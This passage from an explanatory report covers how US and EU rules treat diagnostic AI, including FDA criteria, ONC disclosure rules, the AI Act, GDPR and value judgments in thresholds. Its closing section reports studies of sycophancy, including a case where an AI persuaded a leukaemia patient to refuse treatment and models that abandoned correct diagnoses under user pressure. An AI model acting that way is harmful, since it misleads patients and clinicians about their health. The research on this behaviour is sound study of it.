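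On the third criterion, the FDA expects software to offer options rather than issue a directive. But it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Some of the FDA's examples show where this leaves different products:

| Software | Does the FDA intend to regulate it as a device? | Main reason |
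|---|---|---|
| Highlights abnormalities on a scan | Yes | It analyses an image |
| Detects possible sepsis from the record and sends an alert | Yes | The decision is urgent |
| Predicts future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | No | The doctor has time to consider the result |
| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | Yes | The decision is urgent |
| Suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results | No | A clinician reviews and finalises the diagnosis |

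The products marked "No" must also meet the fourth criterion. Software that gives recommendations directly to patients is a device, because the exemption covers only tools for professionals.

### Can the clinician review the basis?

The fourth criterion is the closest that federal device law comes to requiring explainability. To meet it, the FDA recommends that a company:

- state the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
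- identify the information the software needs, how to obtain it and how good it has to be
- describe in plain language how developers built and tested the software, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies
- show relevant facts about the patient alongside the recommendation, and point out missing or unexpected data

Most of this is system transparency. The FDA accepts machine learning as a method, and its recommendations apply to software of any complexity, proprietary or not. A company can therefore keep its network's weights secret, but it can't cite secrecy as a reason not to describe the training data. The FDA also says it helps if clinicians can see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching her data to the criteria in a guideline.

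One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a woman's annual mammogram, based on her record and the radiologist's findings. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The software fails the fourth criterion, even though the maker describes its purpose, users, outputs and overall performance, and the decision isn't urgent. The clinician can't tell which information the software took from the record, or whether the developers kept the training cases separate from the test cases. The clinician also can't see how the cases varied by site, breast density or ethnicity, or which variables influenced the recommendation.

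That last item is a problem for language models because the reasons they write often omit what determined the answer. A company could appear to meet the recommendation with text that misrepresents how the model works. A tool that links each suggestion to a published guideline is easier to review, since the clinician can at least open the guideline and check whether it applies.

Software for urgent decisions automatically fails the criterion because the clinician probably won't have time to review anything. The FDA also says that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly, though the pathology experiment on time pressure only partly supports this.

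The criterion's main weakness is that it concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so a product could meet every recommendation even if its users never read the material. The FDA says developers may sometimes need to test usability, but a company doesn't have to show that clinicians who receive all this information catch more errors. Sarah Jabbour's experiment with biased models showed that information doesn't guarantee that they will.

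A product that fails the criterion can still be sold, but it remains a device, and its maker has to satisfy the FDA. In effect, companies can either let clinicians check the basis of a recommendation or let the agency check the product. Alex John London would probably approve of the second option, provided the agency's check is rigorous. But most AI devices reach the market after their makers show they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which is much weaker evidence than a trial showing that patients benefit.

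### Thirty-one facts about a predictive model

Separate federal rules cover health record systems, which supply many of the predictive models that American hospitals use. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for record software. Certification is voluntary, but Medicare reduces payments to hospitals that don't use certified software, so the large vendors seek it.

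Under a rule known as HTI-1, certified vendors have had to describe 31 "source attributes" of each predictive model they supply since January 1, 2025. They fall into nine groups:

| Group | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and output | 4 | What the score means |
| Purpose | 4 | Which patients the model is for |
| Uses to avoid | 2 | Known risks and limitations |
| Training data and inputs | 4 | Whom the developers left out |
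| Fairness in development | 2 | How they tried to reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Who tested the model elsewhere |
| Measured performance | 5 | Accuracy on outside data |
| Monitoring | 4 | How often someone checks its accuracy |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer revises it |

Vendors had to show this information only to users of the software, not publish it. They didn't have to carry out an external validation, but if they had none to report, the software had to display a notice that the information was missing. Such a notice would have helped the hospitals that adopted Epic's first sepsis model years before independent researchers published a test of it.

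On October 28, 2026, ONC published a rule, HTI-5, that removes the requirement. According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), most of the rule takes effect on December 27 and the rest on January 1, 2027. ONC argues that cutting certification requirements will reduce the burden on developers and leave them more time for what hospitals and doctors need. It also expects lower barriers to entry to bring in more competitors and give buyers more choice. It wants the programme to concentrate on standard interfaces for exchanging health data, which AI tools could then use.

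The argument about burden is partly persuasive. Writing and updating 31 descriptions takes work, which is harder for a small company than for Epic. Doctors are also unlikely to read such a long list while treating a patient, and hospitals can still ask for the information before they sign a contract.

But competition helps hospitals only if they can compare products, and the source attributes gave them the same kinds of facts about each one. A large hospital group may be able to get these facts by threatening to buy elsewhere. Independent hospitals have less bargaining power and were already much less likely to use predictive models. The gaps that Fehr and colleagues found in what makers publish suggest that leaving the matter to the market hasn't worked well in Europe.

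Disclosing the most important facts also seems to take little work, since a competent developer already knows who was in the training data and whether anybody has tested the model in another hospital. ONC could have reduced the list to ten items and kept most of the benefit.

The FDA's fourth criterion will encourage some vendors to describe their data and tests. But it applies only to software whose makers want to avoid device regulation, and it doesn't set a standard format that would make products easy to compare.

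### What must American doctors tell patients?

Neither of these federal rules requires anyone to tell a patient about AI, but some state laws do. One of the broadest is Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 1, 2025, which requires practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes to tell their patients. The law explicitly covers recommendations about diagnosis or treatment that draw on the patient's record. Practitioners must also review all records that AI creates.

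Two more state laws took effect on January 1, 2026. One, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, requires providers to disclose AI used in relation to a health service or treatment by the day they first provide it, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The wording is awkward because it refers to disclosing that a person is "interacting with" an AI system, and a woman whose mammogram is analyzed by software isn't interacting with it in any ordinary sense. Senate Bill 1188 covers her more clearly.

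California's Assembly Bill 489 forbids AI products from using titles or phrases that imply their advice comes from a licensed professional. The state's main disclosure law, Assembly Bill 3030, dates from a year earlier. If a clinic uses generative AI to write to patients about their health, the message must say so and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. The law doesn't cover software that only helps a doctor make a diagnosis.

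California doesn't require a notice when a professional reviews the AI's output. This is reasonable if the reviewer would notice mistakes, but clinicians in experiments often accepted wrong AI advice. Texas requires a notice even with professional review, but it need not include the software's error rate or the doctor's own opinion. A notice that says only "We use AI in diagnosis" might satisfy Texas law without helping patients make decisions.

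### The Pieces Technologies settlement

States can also act against misleading claims about AI under ordinary consumer law. Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sold software that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals used it. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. (A hallucination is a false statement that a language model makes up.)

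The Texas attorney general investigated Pieces and concluded that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing but settled in September 2024 without paying a fine. It agreed to define any accuracy measure it advertises, explain how it calculates that measure, and tell customers about its products' known limitations.

The advertised rate would have been very hard to establish. Even if reviewers found no severe hallucinations, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. A hospital could do this calculation only if the company told it how many summaries reviewers had checked.

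The case shows that a state can require companies to be honest about accuracy without passing a law on AI. But consumer law works best against companies that make specific claims. A competitor that published no error rate would have been much harder to pursue, although hospitals would have known even less about its product.

### What the AI Act gives hospitals

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, and a system can qualify in two ways. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices, if an outside body must assess the product before sale. Annex III lists uses of AI in eight areas, such as education, employment and policing.

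Most diagnostic software is high-risk by the first route, because European device law generally requires an outside assessment of software that informs diagnostic decisions. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that simple devices certified by their own makers are not classed as high-risk.

*Article 13* of the EU AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. For diagnostic software, the provider is usually the manufacturer, and the deployer is the hospital or practice. The instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and how the provider measured it, and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. "When appropriate", they must also give results for particular groups of patients and information about the training data.

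This information would fill many of the gaps that Fehr and colleagues found, although it goes to the hospital and not necessarily to the public. The phrase "when appropriate" gives manufacturers some room to leave things out. A hospital considering software for skin lesions should insist that the manufacturer include results for patients with dark skin.

Article 13 doesn't clearly require an explanation of each result. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A black-box system could probably comply if its instructions for radiologists covered what the score means, how often it is wrong and when not to rely on it.

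*Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override the output, and stop the system. Under *Article 26*, the hospital must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers. The Act names the bias in the provider's duties, but hospitals, as deployers, control much of what might reduce it, such as how long doctors have for each scan and whether they record their own reading before seeing the AI's. Making doctors aware of the bias is also a weak remedy, since wrong advice misled even the physicians in Pakistan who had been trained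 in AI.

Hospitals must also monitor high-risk systems, suspend them if they appear to present a serious risk, and keep the automatic logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months. Six months is too short for breast screening, where a missed cancer may not be found for two years. A hospital that deleted its logs after the minimum period couldn't check whether the software had flagged the original mammogram.

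### Why these duties won't apply until 2028

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed these duties. They will apply to Annex III systems from December 2, 2027, and to medical devices and other Annex I products from August 2, 2028. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The law firm Taylor Wessing gives the original dates as August 2026 and August 2027.

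The amendment moved machinery out of the main regime but left medical devices in it, so devices will have to comply with both the AI Act and device law. To avoid duplication, the Commission must specify by August 2, 2027 which of the Act's duties it will limit where product law already gives equal or better protection. It may limit Articles 13 and 14, among other provisions, as long as the overall level of protection doesn't fall. In December 2025, the Commission proposed a revision of device law that could change the arrangement again.

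Systems sold before the deadline are also exempt from the new duties unless the manufacturer later makes significant changes to the design. If at least one unit is sold in time, the exemption also covers later copies of the same model. A private clinic could therefore buy a mammography product in 2031 without any right to the information in Article 13. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, which could include many public hospitals, must comply by August 2, 2030.

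The exemption is practical, since manufacturers would otherwise have to reassess every old device at once. But it also gives manufacturers a reason to delay major improvements or describe them as minor. The law shouldn't make a company hesitate to release an update like the newer version of Transpara, which did better on average in the Norwegian comparison.

Hospitals must already take measures to support the "AI literacy" of staff who use AI, taking into account the patients it will affect. The 2026 amendment made clear that hospitals don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy.

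### Must European patients be told?

For most diagnostic software, the AI Act doesn't require anyone to tell patients that AI is being used, even after 2028. Article 26(11) requires deployers to inform people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them, but only if the system is listed in Annex III. The right to an explanation in Article 86 is also limited to systems listed there. Annex III doesn't include diagnosis as such, so neither provision normally applies to software that reads mammograms.

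Where the duty does apply, people should learn the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and their right to an explanation, according to a recital to the Act quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. National laws on informed consent may require more, and the Act doesn't stop doctors from voluntarily telling patients about the AI.

Some medical uses do fall under Annex III. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu includes systems that classify emergency calls, triage emergency patients or set prices for health insurance. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples from the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines. These include software that listens to emergency calls for signs of a life-threatening condition, much like the cardiac arrest software in Copenhagen, and software that decides the order in which an emergency department sees its patients.

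The examples also include software that public authorities use to evaluate who is eligible for preventive screening, such as mammograms, and to invite them. A woman would therefore have a right to know that AI helped decide whether to invite her, but not that AI helped read her mammogram, even though the reading affects her health at least as much as the invitation does.

The draft guidelines might classify more diagnostic tools as high-risk through the rules on biometrics. Annex III covers systems that use biometric data to sort people by sensitive characteristics, which can include health. According to Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), a law firm's commentary, one example is a system that observes how patients walk and assigns them to early or advanced stages of a disease. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines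 on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) also count heartbeats and electrical recordings of the heart and brain as biometric data.

On this reading, a patient might have to be told about software that finds heart disease in a heart tracing but not about software that finds cancer in an X-ray, which would be hard to justify. The Act defines biometric data as data resulting from "specific technical processing" relating to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. A chest X-ray arguably fits this definition too, but it seems unlikely that legislators meant to put most medical imaging under rules on biometrics. The draft isn't binding, and the final guidelines should settle the question.

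A separate rule covers patients who use AI themselves. Since August 2, 2026, AI providers have had to design their systems so that people know when they are interacting directly with AI, according to the European Commission. This rule helps a patient who describes her symptoms to a hospital's chatbot, but not one whose doctor types them in for her.

### The right to an explanation in data-protection law

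European patients may have a stronger right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). If a decision is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects, the patient can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". When the decision uses health data, the GDPR normally also requires the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

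In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice explained what people must be told about automated decisions that affect them. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the system had actually applied to her data. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, because she couldn't understand it. Telling her how much different data about her would have changed the result might be enough.

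The imaginary sepsis score shows how this could work. A 70-year-old patient with a lactate of 3 had a 38% risk. If his lactate were 2, *z* would fall from −0.5 to −1.4, and his risk to about 20%. The hospital could tell him this, and he could object if the laboratory had mishandled his blood sample.

An equivalent explanation for a mammogram is much harder to give. Telling a woman that her score would have been lower if certain pixels had been darker wouldn't help her challenge it. Covering the suspicious area and running the software again wouldn't reliably show whether that area affected the score, either.

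Companies can't refuse to give an explanation simply by claiming that it would reveal a trade secret. The court said they must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. The right is therefore more useful when a company is withholding information than when the system itself is hard to understand, because a court order can't make a system less complex.

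The right usually doesn't apply when a doctor uses AI to help make a diagnosis, because the decision isn't solely automated. It is more likely to cover a system like IDx-DR, which gives its result without a clinician.

A diagnosis may count as an automated decision if the doctor nearly always accepts the software's answer. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it. A patient could argue that her doctor relied on a risk score in the same way. To answer her, the hospital would need records showing how often its doctors overrule the software.

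Article 86 of the AI Act covers only Annex III systems, but it doesn't require the decision to be solely automated. The deployer has to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where the GDPR doesn't already give the person a right to an explanation, as an opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc points out.

The United Kingdom changed its version of these rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, so the rules still apply when a doctor approves every result without looking at it. The Act relaxes many restrictions on automated decisions but keeps tighter ones for health data. People can comment on an automated decision, ask for human intervention and contest the result.

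### Who must be told what?

| Rule | Who receives the information | What they must learn | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's fourth criterion | Clinicians | The purpose, inputs, data, tests and basis of a recommendation | Now, if the maker wants to avoid device regulation |
| ONC's source attributes | Users of certified record software | 31 facts about each predictive model | From January 2025 until HTI-5 removes them |
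| Texas Senate Bill 1188 | Patients | That the practitioner uses AI for diagnosis | Since September 2025 |
| California Assembly Bill 3030 | Patients | That AI wrote a message about their health, and how to reach a human | Since January 2025, unless a professional reviewed the message |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Hospitals and the staff who oversee AI | Purpose, accuracy, limits and how to oversee the system | From August 2028 for medical devices |
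| AI Act, Article 26(11) | People affected by an Annex III system | That the system makes or helps to make decisions about them | From December 2027, but not for most diagnostic devices |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People adversely affected by a decision using an Annex III system | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Not for most diagnostic devices |
| AI Act, Article 50 | People who interact directly with AI | That they are dealing with AI | Since August 2026 |
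| GDPR | People who ask about a solely automated decision | How the system used their data to reach the result | Now |

No rule in the table gives a patient all the facts she would need to challenge an ordinary AI-supported diagnosis. In Texas, she learns that her doctor used AI, but not necessarily how often the AI is wrong. In Germany, the hospital will have the error rate, but the AI Act won't require the hospital to tell her. Combining the two duties would add little work, because a doctor who has to mention the software could give its error rate in the same sentence.

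None of these rules requires the independent audits that the World Health Organization recommends for large multimodal models, which can work with both text and images. The WHO has no power to impose such duties, but it says governments should make the audits compulsory after developers release a model for large-scale use. It also says the published results should show separate outcomes for groups such as older or disabled people. A patient could then look up how well a system works for people like her, even if her doctor never mentions it.

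## Whose goals and values does a diagnostic system serve?

An auditor can confirm that a system is accurate for every group of patients without noticing that it predicts the wrong thing. This is a simple case of the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue the goals and respect the values that people intend. In medicine, it often starts when developers train a system to predict something that is easy to measure but only partly matches what doctors and patients care about.

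### Predicting cost instead of illness

American health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so many health systems use software to decide who gets one. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used product that ranked patients by how much their care was likely to cost. Cost looks like a sensible proxy for need because sick people cost more to treat on average and payment records are easy to get.

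But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be considerably sicker to get the same score. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out that the software predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. It wasn't inaccurate in the usual sense. But suppose two patients are equally ill, and one sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year, while the other can't get time off work and costs $7,000. A system that predicts both figures perfectly will put the first patient ahead of the second.

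*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would therefore have passed ordinary testing. External validation wouldn't have helped either if the other hospitals had the same inequality. Adding more data could have made things worse. People who live far from a clinic may cost less because they rarely go, so a model given that distance would predict cost more accurately but need less accurately.

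*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the findings concern one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and that Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a fairer and more accurate version. The remedy was to change what the algorithm predicts. According to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, predicting a more direct measure of medical need improves both accuracy and equity.

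This product chose people for extra care rather than diagnosing them, but diagnostic systems can have the same fault. Epic's first sepsis model learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, and the pneumonia models learned to predict who would die after normal treatment, which made asthma look protective. Breast-screening software has a subtler version of the problem. Developers train it to find cancers, but a woman wants to know about cancers that would harm her. Nobody can label the training scans by whether a cancer would cause harm, because doctors treat nearly all the cancers they find and so never learn which ones would have been harmless.

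### The value judgment in a threshold

Even a system with the right target needs a threshold, and the right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a false alarm costs a woman *F* and a missed cancer costs her *M*, where "cost" covers everything that matters to her, including fear, pain and lost years of life. If her probability of cancer is *p*, then:

expected cost of calling her back = (1 − *p*) × *F*

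expected cost of not calling her back = *p* × *M*

Calling her back is better when the second is larger, which means when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

A woman who thinks a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a false alarm should want more tests if her probability is above 1/20, or 5%. One who thinks it is four times as bad should want them only above 1/5, or 20%. Now suppose the software gives both women a probability of 12%. Among 100 women with that result, 12 have cancer and 88 don't. Counting each false alarm as 1:

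| | A miss is 19 times worse | A miss is 4 times worse |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 5% | 20% |
| Cost of calling back all 100 | 88 | 88 |
| Cost of calling back none | 228 | 48 |
| Better choice at 12% | More tests | No more tests |

The two women agree about the medical facts and disagree only about which mistake is worse, and neither is irrational. Software that displays only "recall" or "no recall" has an answer to that question built in, and it applies the same answer to both of them.

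The formula can also be used to work out how a given threshold weighs misses against false alarms. If the software recommends a recall only above a threshold *t*, a miss counts as (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false alarm. At a threshold of 2%, a miss counts as 49 times as bad. At 70%, a false alarm counts as more than twice as bad as a missed cancer, which hardly any patient would accept. The developer may have picked 70% only to keep the number of alerts manageable, but the effect on patients is the same as if the developer had judged false alarms to be worse than missed cancers.

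The calculation needs well-calibrated probabilities, and *F* depends on the follow-up test. A false alarm that leads to an ultrasound is much less bad than one that leads to a biopsy, so the same woman can reasonably have a different threshold for each.

### Can the software leave values to the patient?

Philosophers call the danger of acting on a wrong conclusion inductive risk. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgments because no evidence proves a hypothesis completely. They must decide how much evidence is enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Showing that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison, for example, requires stronger evidence than showing that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

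Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Jonathan Birch, Kathleen Creel and colleagues made a similar proposal for medical AI in 2022. They argued that software should either show the clinician its probability or combine it with the patient's own values to make a recommendation. It shouldn't apply one threshold to everybody. Stanford HAI, where Creel was a fellow, explains in its account of the proposal that patients differ in how they weigh an unnecessary procedure against a missed condition.

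Birch and colleagues suggested finding out what patients value through a questionnaire like the ones financial advisers use to assess clients' risk tolerance. They acknowledged that the wording of the questions may affect the answers, that many patients have never heard of overdiagnosis, and that some have no settled preference. Someone still has to choose a default threshold for those without a settled preference, so the proposal reduces the developer's influence without removing it.

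Showing a probability doesn't make the software free of values either. Rudner anticipated Jeffrey's reply and said that a scientist who reports a probability has still accepted that the probability is correct. In 2000, Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier choices, such as how to describe the evidence. In one of her examples, pathologists examined the same slides of rats' livers from a dioxin study and disagreed about which showed tumours. Doctors who label training images face the same choice with borderline cases. If they label every doubtful mole a melanoma, the software's probabilities will be higher than if they label only the clear cases that way.

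This is a good reason to publish how the doctors labelled the images, but not to give up on Birch's proposal. A label that is slightly too cautious does much less damage than a threshold set without considering the patient at all. The proposal suits some settings better than others. A dermatologist can ask a patient whether he would rather accept a small scar or a small risk, but a programme that screens 100,000 women would need a quick way to collect and update their answers.

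### Value-flexible systems

Rosalind McDougall had raised a similar worry in 2019 about treatment recommendations. IBM's Watson for Oncology ranked cancer treatments by how long patients were likely to live without the disease, but some patients would accept a shorter life with fewer side effects. McDougall argued that the ranking hid a value judgment that the patient hadn't made, and that doctors and patients might mistake it for the medically correct answer. She thought the patient's values should drive the ranking, so discussing them afterward would be too late. She therefore called for "value-flexible" systems, which can rank the options differently for patients with different goals.

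In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Di Nucci replied that Watson was only machine learning, not AI, and that machine learning is particularly well suited to accounting for differences between patients. Di Nucci also argued that Watson gives advice while the doctor and patient still decide, and suggested that adding the patient's values could make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical.

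The first objection is mostly about words, and the second supports McDougall, who wanted developers to build systems that do this. In *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, McDougall (2019) replied to Di Nucci that such systems bring both risks and opportunities for shared decisions. The third objection would be stronger if Watson had only supplied evidence, but its ranked list already puts one goal above others, and people who find automated advice persuasive may never consider the options below the first.

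The worry about opacity is better founded. If the software ranks a treatment third, the doctor needs to know whether this is because it works badly or because the patient dislikes its side effects. The software can make this clear by reporting its medical estimates separately from the patient's preferences. Suppose treatment A gives an 80% chance of surviving five years and a 40% chance of severe side effects, while B gives 74% and 10%. Compared with B, A raises the chance of survival by six percentage points and the chance of severe side effects by 30. So B is better for anyone who thinks severe side effects are more than a fifth (6/30) as bad as dying within five years. The doctor can show the patient all of these numbers, none of which depends on the patient's preferences.

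Debrabander and Mertes's *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (2021) proposes using value-congruence to test how systems that rank treatments, such as Watson, affect patients' choices. Researchers would ask patients what matters to them and check whether the treatments they choose fit. They already use this measure to judge the leaflets and videos that help patients choose a treatment. If patients who care most about avoiding side effects keep choosing the harshest treatment when Watson ranks it first, the ranking is probably swaying their choices.

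### How values get into a language model

A language model has no single threshold or ranking rule that anyone could inspect. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, trace how people's values enter at every stage:

| Stage | What people decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First training | Which text to include | OpenAI removed erotic content from GPT-4's training data |
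| Fine-tuning | Which answers count as good | About 40 contractors helped to shape InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model |
| Use | What role to give the model | A doctor and an insurer can instruct it differently |

Much simpler tools also contain value judgments. Until 2021, guidelines for estimating kidney function recommended adjusting the result if the patient was Black. This was meant to improve accuracy, but critics said it delayed some patients' eligibility for transplants. Anyone could read the adjustment in the formula and object to it, which is much harder when 40 contractors' opinions are encoded in a model's billions of weights.

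Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the case of a healthy but fairly short 14-year-old boy who might receive growth hormone. As his doctor, it wrote to the insurer to request the treatment. As the insurer, it refused the request, and as his parents, it gently talked him out of the treatment. This shows how easily GPT-4 argues for whoever is giving the instructions. It is weaker evidence of the model's own leanings, because the prompts for the doctor and the parents told it which side to take.

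To measure those leanings, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 12 language models and 25 US physicians 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In one, a psychiatrist could hold a patient against his will or let him go. The researchers scored how each option treated four values: autonomy, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. An option got +1 for promoting a value, −1 for violating it and 0 otherwise. With Δ as the difference between the two options' scores on a value, they found the weights *w* that best explained each participant's choices:

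log-odds of choosing the first option = *w*₁Δ(autonomy) + *w*₂Δ(beneficence) + *w*₃Δ(nonmaleficence) + *w*₄Δ(justice)

They then converted the weights to shares that add up to 100%. Autonomy's share was 43.7% for the physicians as a group but only 6.1% to 12.8% for four of the models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. The other eight models were no further from the group than most individual physicians.

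The exact shares are uncertain. When other physicians rescored the options, the top value stayed the same for only six of the 12 models, although the ranking of models by distance from the physicians was fairly stable. The physicians were also unpaid volunteers, mostly recruited through academic centres, and a model whose values are close to theirs may still differ from their patients' values.

The models' consistency is more troubling. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. But a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. A patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can find a doctor with different ones, but if her hospital network uses one model everywhere, a second opinion may reflect the same priorities.

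Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested whether models adjust their recommendations when patients say what they want. Four models received a cancer case and a chest discomfort case, with statements of the patient's values, such as preferring quality of life to length of life. Each model rated how aggressive its recommendation was from 1 to 5. Every model acknowledged the patient's values every time, but the ratings moved by only 13% to 27% of the possible range on average. They moved in the expected direction 62.5% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Telling GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before answering didn't help.

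This was a small pilot, and the models rated themselves. A small shift can also be right, since a patient with chest discomfort may need the same urgent tests whatever his general outlook. But a doctor who reads "given your preference for fewer side effects" shouldn't assume the preference changed the recommendation. She can check by entering the opposite preference and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

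### Instructions, preferences, interests and values

People can agree that a diagnostic system should serve the patient and still disagree about what it should do. In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished several things that an aligned AI might follow, including a person's instructions, preferences, interests and values. Suppose a woman with a sudden, severe headache tells a chatbot that she has a migraine and asks for a note to her employer saying so.

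| What the chatbot follows | What it does | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Her instructions | Writes the note | She may have bleeding in the brain |
| Her preferences | Helps her avoid hospital, which she hates | She may not know that such headaches can be dangerous |
| Her interests | Urges her to get a scan now | It may pressure her into care she has good reasons to refuse |
| Moral values | Weighs her health, her right to refuse and other patients' needs | People disagree about the weights |

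A good doctor would tell a patient that her headache could be dangerous and strongly recommend a scan, but would let her refuse. The doctor serves her interests first, then respects her preferences once she is informed. This is different from simply following her instructions, and a chatbot trained mainly to do what users ask could easily get it wrong.

Other people also have goals for the system. Return to the threshold for a mammogram:

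| | A reason to want a lower threshold | A reason to want a higher one |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Fear of a missed cancer | Fear of an unnecessary biopsy |
| Radiologist | A missed cancer could lead to a lawsuit | Each false alarm takes time |
| Hospital | It may earn money from extra tests | It may have too few radiologists |
| Insurer | Early treatment may be cheaper | It pays for the tests |

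Yu and colleagues conclude from decades of research on medical decisions that the utilities of competing parties (how much each values the possible outcomes) are fundamentally incompatible. Averaging them wouldn't solve the problem, because the average would give weight to the hospital's financial interest, which shouldn't count in a diagnosis at all.

Some of the other reasons should count. If radiologists spend all their time on women with a 1% risk, women with a 30% risk will wait longer. A public screening programme may therefore set a higher threshold than some women would choose, as long as it says so and gives its reasons. It must not present the threshold as a medical finding. The estimated probability should stay the same whoever is paying. A woman who is told that her risk is 12% and that the programme recalls women at 15% then knows that she is missing out on a test, and can challenge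 the threshold or pay for the test herself.

Gabriel argued that because people reasonably disagree about values, developers should look for principles for AI that people with different views could accept as fair, rather than pick the true morality and build it in. This approach works well for setting thresholds and allocating scarce beds, but it is less useful to the woman with the headache, who needs an answer that fits her own life.

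### Telling users what they want to hear

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the truth. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* attributes it to aligning a model too strongly with users' views. Companies fine-tune models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often like to hear that they are right.

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia. An AI convinced him that he had a rare complication and that the treatment his oncologist recommended would make it worse. He refused the treatment even after two doctors whose study the AI had cited said the AI was wrong. He changed his mind too late and died of the cancer.

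The researchers then tested nine models on 1,391 written cases. After each model gave its five most likely diagnoses, a simulated patient insisted three times on a wrong diagnosis, without adding any symptoms. On average, the models made the patient's diagnosis their first choice in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when that diagnosis was close to the correct one. The next table compares the free versions of two popular chatbots with the weakest model on the accuracy test.

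| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed its first choice when the patient named a close but wrong diagnosis | 29.5% | 41.5% | 79.2% |
| Adopted a disease the researchers had made up | 0% | 2.8% | 50.0% |
| Accuracy lost on exam-style cases | About 12 points | About 12 points | 31.9 points |

The newer commercial models rarely accepted an invented disease, but they often switched to a third diagnosis that nobody had suggested. When a patient expressed doubt without naming a disease, the average model changed its first choice 65% of the time. So sycophancy includes treating an objection as evidence of error, as well as adopting the user's belief.

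Patients who said that they had a rare disease and that doctors kept dismissing them were the most persuasive, at 43%. Some of them would be right in real life, and a chatbot that never changed its answer would fail them. But these patients reported no new symptoms, and in the scored conversations they were always wrong. The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning, which might have changed the results.

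AI models can flatter doctors as well as patients. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials on five models whose weights anyone can download. After a model had answered a medical question correctly, the user challenged it with a false claim. The models gave in 9% of the time when the user claimed to be a physician, compared with 5% for a layperson. Giving more weight to physicians is reasonable in general, but a doctor who asks for a second opinion wants to find her own mistakes, and this deference can make them harder to find.

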